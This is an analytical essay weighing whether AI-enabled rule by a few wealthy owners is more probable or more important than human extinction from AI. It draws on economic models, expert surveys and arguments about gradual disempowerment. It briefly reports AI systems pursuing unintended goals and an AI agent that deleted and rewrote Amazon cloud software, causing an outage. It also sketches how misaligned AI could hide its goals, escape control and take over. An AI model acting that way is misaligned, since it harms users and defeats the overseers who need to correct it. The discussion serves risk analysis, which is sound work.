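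This history counts against a proposal in AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Assadi would let AI systems own property so that they have a stake in keeping ownership secure. He thinks they would then leave human owners alone, even if they had no use for human work, because seizing human property might disrupt capital markets as a whole. But Henry took one group's land while other landowners kept theirs. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to do the same to humans if humans don't lose their wealth quickly enough in other ways.

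*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI would also have reason to hold back because taking everything would destroy human output, a source of its own wealth. This argument does not apply to a self-sufficient AI, and under full automation an AI would be self-sufficient.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when an AI that cares nothing for people would still gain by leaving them well off. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of them to live as well as they did before AI. Giving up that tenth costs the AI a tenth of its output. The AI gains from the arrangement only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without human help. If θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce alone,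 and x is the share that people need, the condition is

θ < 1 − x

This assumes that x is also enough to keep people working. Under full automation θ is 1, so no such arrangement exists unless people could destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. If they can't, they keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni's conclusion also applies to economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live on income from what they own under a law that humans and AI both accept.

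### If AI obeys its owners

These arguments concern AI systems with goals of their own. If AI reliably obeyed its owners, they could use it to enforce their property rights. Today a landlord who wants to evict a thousand households needs bailiffs to do it, and some may refuse. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents that could detect and punish even the most minor offences. Such "perfect enforcement" could suppress civil disobedience and give the people who control the agents unprecedented legal power.

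Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, develops this reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can keep making copies until wages barely cover the cost of running each copy, and governments can tax the rest. Davidson concludes that economic power would become highly concentrated, but among humans. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies could lose power by accident, because truthful AI advisers would warn them.

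Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though he calls his notes very rough. His argument is weaker if competition forces leaders to ignore the warnings. He thinks the leaders could agree on limits because there are so few of them, but a small number of nuclear powers still built tens of thousands of warheads.

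Mowshowitz expects AI systems to take charge by default, but he allows that a limited group of people might keep control even of superintelligent AI. He would expect such a group to keep power and share some of its wealth, but let inequality approach its maximum. This outcome closely resembles the country of three hundred families, so even a leading critic does not rule it out. The disagreement is about whether developers can make very capable AI obey, and some evidence suggests this will be difficult. Mohseni cites several experiments in which AI systems acted as if they had goals their developers did not intend.

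The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the outcome is possible but unlikely. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), he gives eight reasons to doubt Rudolf Laine's argument that AI would make existing inequality permanent. AI might kill everyone, or it might be benevolent enough to redistribute wealth itself. Governments might require AI to obey them instead of the companies that made it, and once the economy no longer needed the rich, voters might then tax them more heavily. Alexander finds this last possibility "pretty likely". His other reasons are that large families could divide fortunes, that rich and poor might settle different planets or live in virtual worlds, that goods might become too plentiful for wealth to matter, and that savings might create new inequalities among everyone else.

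In his example, saving does little to narrow the gap at the top. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, a person who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million. Someone who started with $1 billion would have $1 trillion, which is still 40,000 times as much.

In a 2026 essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline", meaning a narrow range of outcomes between annihilation and plenty. His earlier essay gives a reason to think that range is wider. In it, he doubts that AI will even out wealth, because companies and governments will each always want AI to obey them. AI that obeys a company is what an oligarch would need. His argument about taxes is stronger, but it works only if voters still control the government.

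### If the economy still needs people

Another claim in the dilemma is that weaker AI could not concentrate wealth very far. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) supports this for the case where AI remains a tool. As long as AI only complements human thinking, its share of income shrinks towards zero as it becomes plentiful. Three hundred families would struggle to acquire nearly everything in such an economy.

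Wealth can become much more concentrated while people still do most of the work. The richest 1 per cent of US households held 22.5 per cent of wealth in 1990 and 32.5 per cent in 2026, so their wealth grew about 1.4 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. If that continued for another 50 years, they would hold about half. The rise so far happened without full automation, though part of it reflects high share prices and could reverse.

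AI could speed up the concentration of wealth while labour is still scarce. Growiec and colleagues expect the ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than that of other capital. Few companies can afford to train the best models, and a company can copy its software almost instantly onto all the hardware available, so the leader may take most of the market. Growiec and colleagues also suggest that AI companies are still keeping prices low to grow quickly. If so, the largest profits would come later, although freely available models could prevent that.

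AI could also protect old fortunes from new rivals. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. Laine uses this example in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* to show how hard it is to turn money into first-rate work. If AI could do the work of the best engineers and founders, money alone might be enough. Trammell and Patel point out that founders and early employees now take part of the gains from fast-growing private firms, so those gains don't all go to people who were already rich. If AI replaced the founders, the large private investors would remain. This could happen even if AI replaced only a small part of the workforce.

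Political choices matter as well. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Acemoglu and Johnson's work on how institutions steer innovation towards automation and surveillance or towards tools that make workers more capable. A government could automate policing long before anyone automated nursing. Owners can also use an early lead to protect their wealth, as California's billionaires did when they persuaded voters to ban future state taxes on financial assets.

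As long as workers are scarce, they can still strike and save from their wages. The objection is therefore convincing against the extreme version, in which a few hundred families own nearly everything. It is much weaker against the claim that owners could become rich enough to weaken courts and regulators, although the defeats of many well-funded candidates in 2026 suggest that this would not happen automatically.

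### Three cases

Who controls what depends on whether AI is a tool, does all the work on its owners' orders, or owns property itself.

| | AI as a tool | Obedient AI does all the work | AI owns property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes everyday decisions | People, with help from AI | AI, on instructions | AI, partly for its own ends |
| Who receives the income | Workers and owners | Owners | AI systems and human owners |
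| Who enforces property rights | Human police and courts | Machines that obey the owners or the state | Machines that may obey nobody |
| What most people can withhold | Their labour | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

When AI is a tool, people can lose control of one system without losing control of the country. Chin and colleagues describe an AI agent that deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud software in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The outage was serious for customers, but it did not change who owned Amazon or who could regulate it.

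If obedient AI does all the work, the people who own the machines may not control them. Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of computing hardware and robots, because hardware would grow more slowly than software and so limit output. But the developer of a robot's software might be able to change whom the robot obeys. Alexander suggests that the US government should ask AI companies whether their models' instructions favour the company or the government when the two conflict. If they favour the company, its executives could defy both the state and their own shareholders. If they favour the government, the people in office would have that power, and billionaires would be as exposed to confiscation as the monasteries were. Perfect obedience could therefore lead either to rule by the rich or to a state that no longer needs to respect anyone's wealth.

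The law would have to change before AI systems could own property openly. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that current law generally treats them as tools, products or services, which cannot hold assets. It also warns that managing someone else's property can become hard to distinguish from owning it, and imagines a thousand AI companions that inherit money and buy an island together. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies that AI systems would run for human owners, who might let the AI spend some of the company's assets on its own goals as a kind of salary. It defends this arrangement by arguing that people would still vote and regulate AI, and that the profits might otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology.

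Even a small salary could eventually give AI systems a large share of capital if they saved and invested it. Suppose they owned 1 per cent of all capital and reinvested everything they earned, while human owners spent a fifth of their returns. AI systems would own half of all capital after about 250 years at a return of 10 per cent a year, or after about 44 years at 100 per cent, without anyone breaking a law or seizing anything.

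Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own property, because a person can have an AI make as much money as possible without letting it own any. If he is right, AI systems will own property only if people choose to let them. As long as voters could reverse that choice, humans would not have lost control in the strict sense. But AI systems that owned half of all capital could hire lobbyists and fund campaigns, as rich people do now, and might prevent a reversal.

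### Whose control counts

The third premise holds for the three hundred families, but not for most citizens if control is meant in the broad sense that Chin and colleagues use. They distinguish control by individuals, by coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and by humanity as a whole. One kind can grow at the expense of another. For example, voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, but the government can use AI to restrict what they say and do.

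Several groups can also lose control at the same time. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through APIs in 2025. A fault at one of these companies could disrupt thousands of firms without giving anyone else more control.

Humanity has no central authority. Its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions, and it has been resilient partly because these rarely fail in the same way at the same time. If three hundred families directed all the machines, there would be fewer independent decision-makers, so their mistakes would be harder for anyone else to correct.

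Mohseni's model applies to this case too. If AI has no goals of its own, the other party in the bargain is the people who control it, and θ becomes the fraction of their output they could produce without everyone else. Under full automation θ is again 1, and unless most people can impose large losses on the owners, their standard of living depends on how much the owners care about them. Keeping them comfortable might take only a small share of resources. If AI made resources a thousand times as productive, people could live as well as before on a thousandth of them. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax would support everyone in great comfort, but he calls such support charity when the recipients have no leverage.

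This dependence need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Those means would fail if obedient AI took orders only from its owners, but they could still work if it also obeyed a court that ruled against those owners.

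## Whether this outcome is more probable than extinction

Even some critics of the scenario accept that a small group might keep control of very capable AI and rule everyone else. The fourth premise is that this is more probable than human extinction. People who believe it mostly cite history, in which new machines have often enriched their owners and none has yet caused human extinction.

### The argument from history

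Butterick argues that AI can damage democracy while working exactly as its makers intend. He borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of a tomato-harvesting machine developed at the University of California, Davis, in the 1950s. It was very productive, but only well-funded growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. None of this required the machine to be misused or to malfunction. Extinction, which Butterick calls "a lightning strike", would need something to go badly wrong.

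The harvester is good evidence that an efficient machine can concentrate ownership. But California was still a democracy in 1973, so the example supports the first premise and not the second. Butterick adds several steps to connect job losses to the loss of democracy. First, AI replaces workers on a large scale. AI companies, rather than the government, then supply people with basics such as food and health care. People come to side with the companies because they depend on them, and a company can cut off its critics, which the US Constitution stops the government from doing with unemployment benefits.

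These steps are plausible, but they require much more than existing trends continuing. In 2026 American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot, which is evidence that they have not sided with the owners. Butterick would reply that these voters don't yet depend on AI companies for food.

Lazar and colleagues argued in 2023 that the greatest dangers of technology have come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. They also expected that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. This limited claim seems right, because a malicious person needs only a capable system, while a rogue AI must also have goals of its own and get past its overseers.

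However, comparing rogue humans with rogue AI is different from comparing oligarchy with extinction. A person who used AI to design a deadly virus might kill everyone without losing control of the AI. If malicious people are the main danger, extinction becomes more probable too.

History is also a poor guide to the probability of human extinction, because only survivors can study it. Suppose technology had wiped out the inhabitants of half of a thousand Earth-like planets. Historians on the other five hundred would all find no such extinction in their own planet's past. The historical record of inequality doesn't have this problem, because people survive inequality and can record it.

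The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who also wrote the 2023 reply with Lazar, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology whose effects will spread gradually, as those of electricity did. They expect normal AI to cause the same kinds of problems as earlier technologies, including job losses in particular occupations, greater inequality, concentrated power and a weaker free press. During the Industrial Revolution, for example, British factory owners grew rich decades before most of their workers could vote. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI is normal, these problems matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

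A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it. The objection is sound, because slow early adoption is weak evidence about what happens once machines can do nearly all work. It also makes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument harder to use in support of the fourth premise. If AI stays normal, extinction is unlikely, but so is a country in which three hundred families own nearly everything. The argument gives the premise better support if the predicted concentration of wealth is milder.

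### Counting the conditions

Butterick writes that his scenario needs "no additional conditions" such as malicious actors or faulty AI. His argument relies on the rule of probability that each added requirement makes an outcome less likely.

Suppose extinction by rogue AI requires AI systems to do five things: acquire goals that conflict with ours, hide those goals from their developers, escape control, defeat every attempt to stop them, and kill everyone. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of extinction is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. An outcome that requires only two steps, each with the same 50 per cent chance, has a probability of 25 per cent.

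The phrase "once the earlier ones have happened" matters because the conditions may share a cause, as Mowshowitz's four assumptions do. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of the five conditions has a 90 per cent chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Anyone who looked at a single condition would still put it at 50 per cent. But the probability of all five is now

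0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 0.30

or ten times as high as before.

The calculation also covers only one route to extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, lists several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A company could accidentally leak a dangerous system or fail to invest in safety research, and thieves could steal a system. AI systems could also pursue a flawed objective or drift from their original goals. If there were ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one of them causing extinction would be 1 − 0.97^10, or 26 per cent, slightly more than the 25 per cent for the outcome with only two conditions.

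Ten independent routes to extinction is surely too high an estimate, since real routes overlap and many would end in a disaster that most people survived. But oligarchy could also arise in several ways, through private fortunes, a government that owns the AI, or control of an automated army. The conditions for oligarchy also share causes, because obedient AI would help its owners both get rich and ignore the courts. Counting conditions therefore can't establish which outcome is more probable unless we also estimate how the conditions depend on each other.

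### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) asked experts about both dangers. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. They estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would cause by 2030, once assuming that governments and companies would do nothing new about AI, and once assuming that they would take practical and affordable measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

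| Risk | Nothing new | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

The experts' estimates do not clearly show whether power centralisation or AI that pursues goals of its own is more likely to end in catastrophe. The estimate for power centralisation is one percentage point higher, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, so the gap means very little. The two estimates also come from partly different people, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralisation and 125 in misaligned AI.

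Like misaligned AI, the other two AI risks in the table could kill everyone, and experts rated both above power centralisation. But adding the figures would not give a probability of extinction. The categories overlap and the probabilities are not independent, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

The larger problem is what the experts meant by "catastrophic". They used a scale with five levels and ten kinds of harm. The top three levels look like this for three of those kinds:

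| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1m to $100m | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100m to $10bn | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100bn or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to rate each risk at the highest severity level that applied to any kind of harm. A $100 billion loss was therefore enough to make a risk catastrophic, even if nobody died and every democracy survived. A 7 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would erase about that much value. One expert complained that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's pay, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society.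 Another, rating power centralisation, was thinking of what investors would lose if big AI companies crushed promising start-ups.

The same scale would probably rate the country of three hundred families only "severe", because democracy failed in one country and not worldwide. If so, the 18 per cent leaves out the outcome this debate is about, unless that outcome also caused a loss of $100 billion. The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The study has no separate figure for oligarchy or for extinction, so it can't show which is more probable.

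A simpler question in the study gives the fourth premise some support. From a list of 24 risks, all the experts could choose up to three that most worried them for the next five years. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent of them, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. Misaligned AI was not among the five most common choices. But five years is a short time for either outcome, and an expert who expected extinction in 2045 would have had no reason to mention it.

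Forecasts of extinction itself are older and lower. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and the large advances in AI since. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. Other participants gave a median of 10 per cent for the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI. The answers therefore depend heavily on the wording, since a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Both questions also combined extinction with a loss of human power that might include permanent rule by a few.

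Definitions matter just as much in shorter-term forecasts. Participants in forecasting tournaments estimated a 0.01 to 0.35 per cent probability of a catastrophe by 2030 that would kill about 800 million people. The Delphi figures for catastrophic harm are at least about fifty times higher. Some of the gap must come from who answered, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

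In a smaller European study, *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 policymakers, academics and other specialists in mid-2024. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55 per cent were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46 per cent about disinformation and 41 per cent about algorithmic discrimination. Only 18 per cent expected AI to pose extreme risks within two decades, and several wrote that they worried more about nearer-term harms to society than about extinction.

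Twenty-two people answered in that round, so 55 per cent is about twelve people and 18 per cent is about four. The percentages are also shares of respondents, not probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance could reasonably say they do not expect it and still consider it the most important risk. The question about democracy was also unlikely to make respondents think of extinction. The study is better evidence of what European specialists worry about than of what will happen.

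### More probable in what sense

Rule by the owners of AI comes in many degrees, so whether it is more probable than extinction, which is a single outcome, depends on the degree. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each row is a special case of the row above it.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one rich democracy becomes like the country of three hundred families | 40% |
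| Most of the world does | 20% |
| Most of the world does, permanently | 5% |
| Most of the world does, permanently, and most lives are barely worth living | 0.25% |

If these figures are right, oligarchy is far more probable than extinction, even if extinction has a 3 per cent chance. But that comparison sets any degree of oligarchy against the worst possible result of AI. Misalignment also has milder forms, some of which are about as certain as growing inequality. Most of the Delphi experts' uncertainty was about how severe the harms would be, not whether they would happen.

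To be as bad as extinction, an oligarchy would have to be worldwide and permanent and leave most people with almost nothing worth having, as in the last row of the table. The probability of this is 0.25 per cent, which is lower than even the superforecasters' estimate for extinction, so comparing the two risks at equal severity reverses their order. Some people would use the third row for this comparison instead, because they regard permanent rule by a few as an existential catastrophe however comfortable life is.

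Both comparisons leave something out, since a mild harm to everyone can matter more than a terrible harm that almost certainly won't happen. Expected harm takes this into account:

expected harm = probability × number of people affected × loss per person

Suppose that extinction takes the rest of a person's life, while living under oligarchs makes those years a tenth less valuable. About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If worldwide oligarchy has a 20 per cent chance and begins soon, the expected harm to them is 0.2 × 8.3 billion × 0.1, which is equivalent to 166 million lives. If extinction would come equally soon, the expected harm is 249 million lives at the AI specialists' estimate of 3 per cent and 32 million at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. People who care only about those now alive would therefore give priority to preventing extinction if they trusted the specialists, and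 to preventing oligarchy if they trusted the superforecasters.

Counting future generations changes the result. If 100 million people would otherwise be born each year for the next thousand years, extinction would also prevent 100 billion people from living.

| Outcome | People now alive | With future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 3% chance | 249 million | 3.2 billion |
| Extinction, 0.38% chance | 32 million | 412 million |
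| Oligarchy for 100 years, 20% chance | 166 million | 366 million |
| Oligarchy for 1,000 years, 20% chance | 166 million | 2.2 billion |

Counting future generations greatly increases the expected harm of extinction relative to that of a temporary oligarchy. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, extinction then has slightly greater expected harm than an oligarchy that lasts a century. But an oligarchy that lasts the whole thousand years also affects every later generation, and its expected harm is again about five times that of extinction.

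Some philosophers deny that never being born harms anyone, so they would reject most of the harm listed for extinction in the right-hand column. They might still count the harm to people born under the oligarchs, who would be worse off than people could have been. On that view, counting future people makes oligarchy look worse relative to extinction.

The loss of a tenth is the least certain number here. Butterick accepts that AI may make most people materially better off, and someone who cares little about politics might feel no loss. If the rulers neglected people as Equatorial Guinea's rulers have, the loss could be far more than a tenth. If the chance of oligarchy is 20 per cent, the loss per person would have to exceed 15 per cent to outweigh a 3 per cent chance of extinction, but 1.9 per cent to outweigh a 0.38 per cent chance. Disagreement about the value of political freedom can therefore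 affect the comparison as much as disagreement about AI.

### Whether the likelier harm should come first

The fifth premise is that governments and researchers should address this harm first. That wouldn't follow even if its expected harm were larger, because priorities also depend on how much a given effort would achieve. If a billion dollars could halve a small risk but barely reduce a large one, the money might be better spent on the small risk.

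Experts in the Delphi study were not asked which measures would work, but its two scenarios give a rough idea of how much they expect practical measures to help. With such measures, their estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm were 7 percentage points lower for power centralisation and 8 points lower for misaligned AI. These figures share the problems of the scale they are based on, and they give no reason to prioritise either risk. One expert said power centralisation was perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

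Lazar and colleagues argued from urgency instead. They thought most signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction saw runaway AI as some way off and dependent on a major scientific advance. If so, they argued, society should give priority to the harm AI was already causing and the inequality it was sure to increase. This argument is weaker now that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics and, in experiments, have acted as if they had goals their developers did not intend. Their argument that society should practise on today's harms before it faces larger ones remains more convincing.

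Waiting to act is risky whether the outcome is institutional erosion or extinction. Ojanen and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to regulate. Wealth taxes and safety rules would both be easier to pass now than later, when AI systems might be able to resist the safety rules.

Lazar and colleagues also suspected that attention to extinction might make the more likely harms worse. It could do so by distracting people from problems such as inequality or bias. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society,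 or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But the experiments measured what people said shortly after reading headlines. Public concern is probably easier to expand than a legislature's timetable or a research budget. A committee that spends a month on a bill about rogue AI can't spend the same month on antitrust law. The immediate harms in the experiments also differ from the slow growth of owners' power, which few people would count as a present effect of AI.

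The other suspicion was that industry leaders warned of extinction out of self-interest. In 2023 these leaders were also calling for regulation, and Lazar and colleagues thought the proposed rules would strengthen the leaders' own position. The 2026 elections do not fit this suspicion well, since Leading the Future, the industry's largest political network, campaigned for light regulation.

Some safety rules could concentrate power, whatever their supporters intend. If a government allowed only three licensed companies to develop the most capable AI, it could watch for misuse more easily, but the owners of those companies would face no new competitors. This might be acceptable to someone who considered only extinction, but not to someone who considered only oligarchy. Which risk takes priority therefore matters a great deal for such rules, and much less for measures that help with both. In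 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, by which they mean the ability to adapt quickly to effects nobody predicted. They originally proposed it as a defence against catastrophe, and now say it also has an important role against more diffuse harms.

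## Two arguments against separating this harm from catastrophic risk

The claim that governments should deal first with the power of AI's owners assumes that this problem is separate from the catastrophes AI safety researchers study. There are two arguments against this assumption. The first is that permanent rule by a few would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. The second is that the damage concentrated wealth does to institutions makes other catastrophes more likely, including a loss of control over AI.

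### Whether permanent rule by a few would count

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which, like Bostrom's, is based on humanity's long-term potential rather than on deaths. The country of three hundred families would meet both definitions if it covered the world, never ended, and cost humanity most of what it could have achieved.

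80,000 Hours describes two ways the loss could be that large. Rulers whom nobody can remove might commit atrocities, as the Khmer Rouge did when they killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in the 1970s. Or they might treat people well but make their own moral errors permanent. If the Romans had done that, slavery might still be legal everywhere. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons for optimism, though it doesn't find them very convincing. AI could make most people richer than anyone is today, and rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to silence or torture their opponents. Whether a comfortable oligarchy would be a drastic loss therefore depends on how much self-government is worth, which the definitions don't specify.

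The word "potential" causes another difficulty. If people under such a regime had a one-in-a-million chance of ever overthrowing it, they would strictly speaking have kept their potential, although they would almost certainly never use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* avoids this problem with a broader concept, the "grand challenge". This is any development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between extinction and an ideal civilisation. A regime that is merely very hard to remove can qualify, and so can one that permanently holds 1 per cent of all resources.

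The argument from definitions is strongest against the fifth premise, that this harm should come first. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction because it would destroy humanity's potential has the same reason to prevent a permanent worldwide oligarchy, so the two belong in the same category.

### How people could lose influence while AI obeys them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system rebelling. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought. They think the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

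People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because customers earn money too. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of US spending. If AI does the work, people lose the wages they use to buy what they want. Employers have strong reasons to automate, since they can copy software instantly and don't owe it a minimum wage. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and another reason to automate.

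Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and most economic activity comes to serve the operations of AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. For example, if people's incomes doubled while land rents rose a hundredfold, they could afford only a fiftieth as much land.

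Cultural ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an idea that badly harmed the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most news and stories. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later reproduce the personality with little prompting. The case is weak evidence for the larger claim, because the harm was small and people did much of the spreading.

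Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about the state mainly on its dependence on taxpayers and soldiers, which Garfinkel, Drago and Laine also describe. They add that the law could become too complicated for people to understand. Politicians would still hold office, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

Harm can spread between these systems through the same connections that people usually expect to keep them in check, such as government regulation of markets. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This is a serious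 objection to relying on a public wealth fund alone.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system do what its user wants is not enough. A company's AI may raise profits, a party's AI may win votes and a news site's AI may hold readers' attention, all as instructed, yet together they may produce a result that hardly anyone would have chosen. People might foresee this and still be unable to prevent it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* profile describes a hypothetical company board that overrules its AI, after which the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better.

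The owners could lose influence in this way too. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes. One lets AI run its companies unsupervised and its fortune grows at 10 per cent a year, while the other checks every important decision and its fortune grows at 8 per cent. After 50 years, the first family is two and a half times as rich as the second. The concentration of wealth in three hundred families might therefore be only a stage on the way to a world that no human directs.

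This pressure depends on competition, however. A single ruler without rivals could keep checking, and so could a small group that agreed to. Very concentrated power might therefore slow or stop the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Davidson similarly argues that a few dozen well-advised leaders would not lose power by accident. The paper therefore supports the case against oligarchy less than it first seems to. It is mainly about humans in general losing power, and the remedy for that could differ from the remedy for rule by a few of them.

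### Whether such a regime could last

Lock-in occurs when a political or economic order becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. Past regimes have not been that stable, but 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why an AI-powered one might be. Strikes and uprisings would be ineffective, for the reasons Garfinkel gives. AI systems could apply a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator died. And if one regime ruled the whole world, no foreign power could defeat it.

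An invented example shows how much depends on all three. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, made up of 2 points from uprisings, 2 from the leader's death and 1 from foreign enemies. Suppose also that AI can make each a hundred times less likely to bring it down.

| What AI suppresses | Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
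|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 8% | Almost zero |
| Uprisings and succession crises | 1.04% | 59% | 0.003% |
| Those two and foreign enemies | 0.05% | 98% | 61% |

A regime that has solved two of its three problems will probably outlive its founders, but it will almost certainly not last a thousand years. The Khmer Rouge show why the third matters. They had crushed nearly all opposition at home, but Vietnam invaded and removed them from power.

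*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes ways to suppress each cause. A ruler could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing the regime's officials and soldiers with fresh copies, so that loyalty never fades. Surveillance and reliable lie detection could expose plots early. Foreign rivals might fall behind, because if growth keeps accelerating, a fixed lead in time becomes an ever larger lead in size. Suppose an economy's size after t periods is e^(t²), and one country is a single period ahead of the rest. Its economy is then e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1), times as large as theirs. The ratio is about 3 at the start, 20 after one period and 148 after two. Real growth need not follow this curve, but if it did, one country could dominate the others without fighting them.

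The simplest objection is that oligarchies and dictatorships have always fallen eventually. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those regimes relied on people and collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, a limit that AI could remove. This explains why history might stop being a guide, but it does not show that an automated regime would be stable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself warns that insiders or foreign hackers could take over an automated army, which might make coups more common. A regime staffed by copies of one model could also fall because of a single flaw that all the copies share. Frequent coups would not amount to lock-in, even if each new regime were no better than the last.

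Citizens would have AI too. 80,000 Hours accepts that if people avoid the other risks, advanced AI might help them notice that they are losing influence and organise against it. An assistant that could explain every clause of a tax bill would make it harder for a company to add a clause in its own favour without the public noticing. How much this helps depends on who controls the assistants. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, people ask their AI advisers about a merger between the two dominant AI companies. Those companies built the advisers, which persuade people that the merger serves the national interest.

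Help from AI could also arrive too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that people can make some agreements only before AI surpasses humans, such as an agreement to share power afterward. A company has a reason to sign such an agreement while it might still lose the race, but not once it has won.

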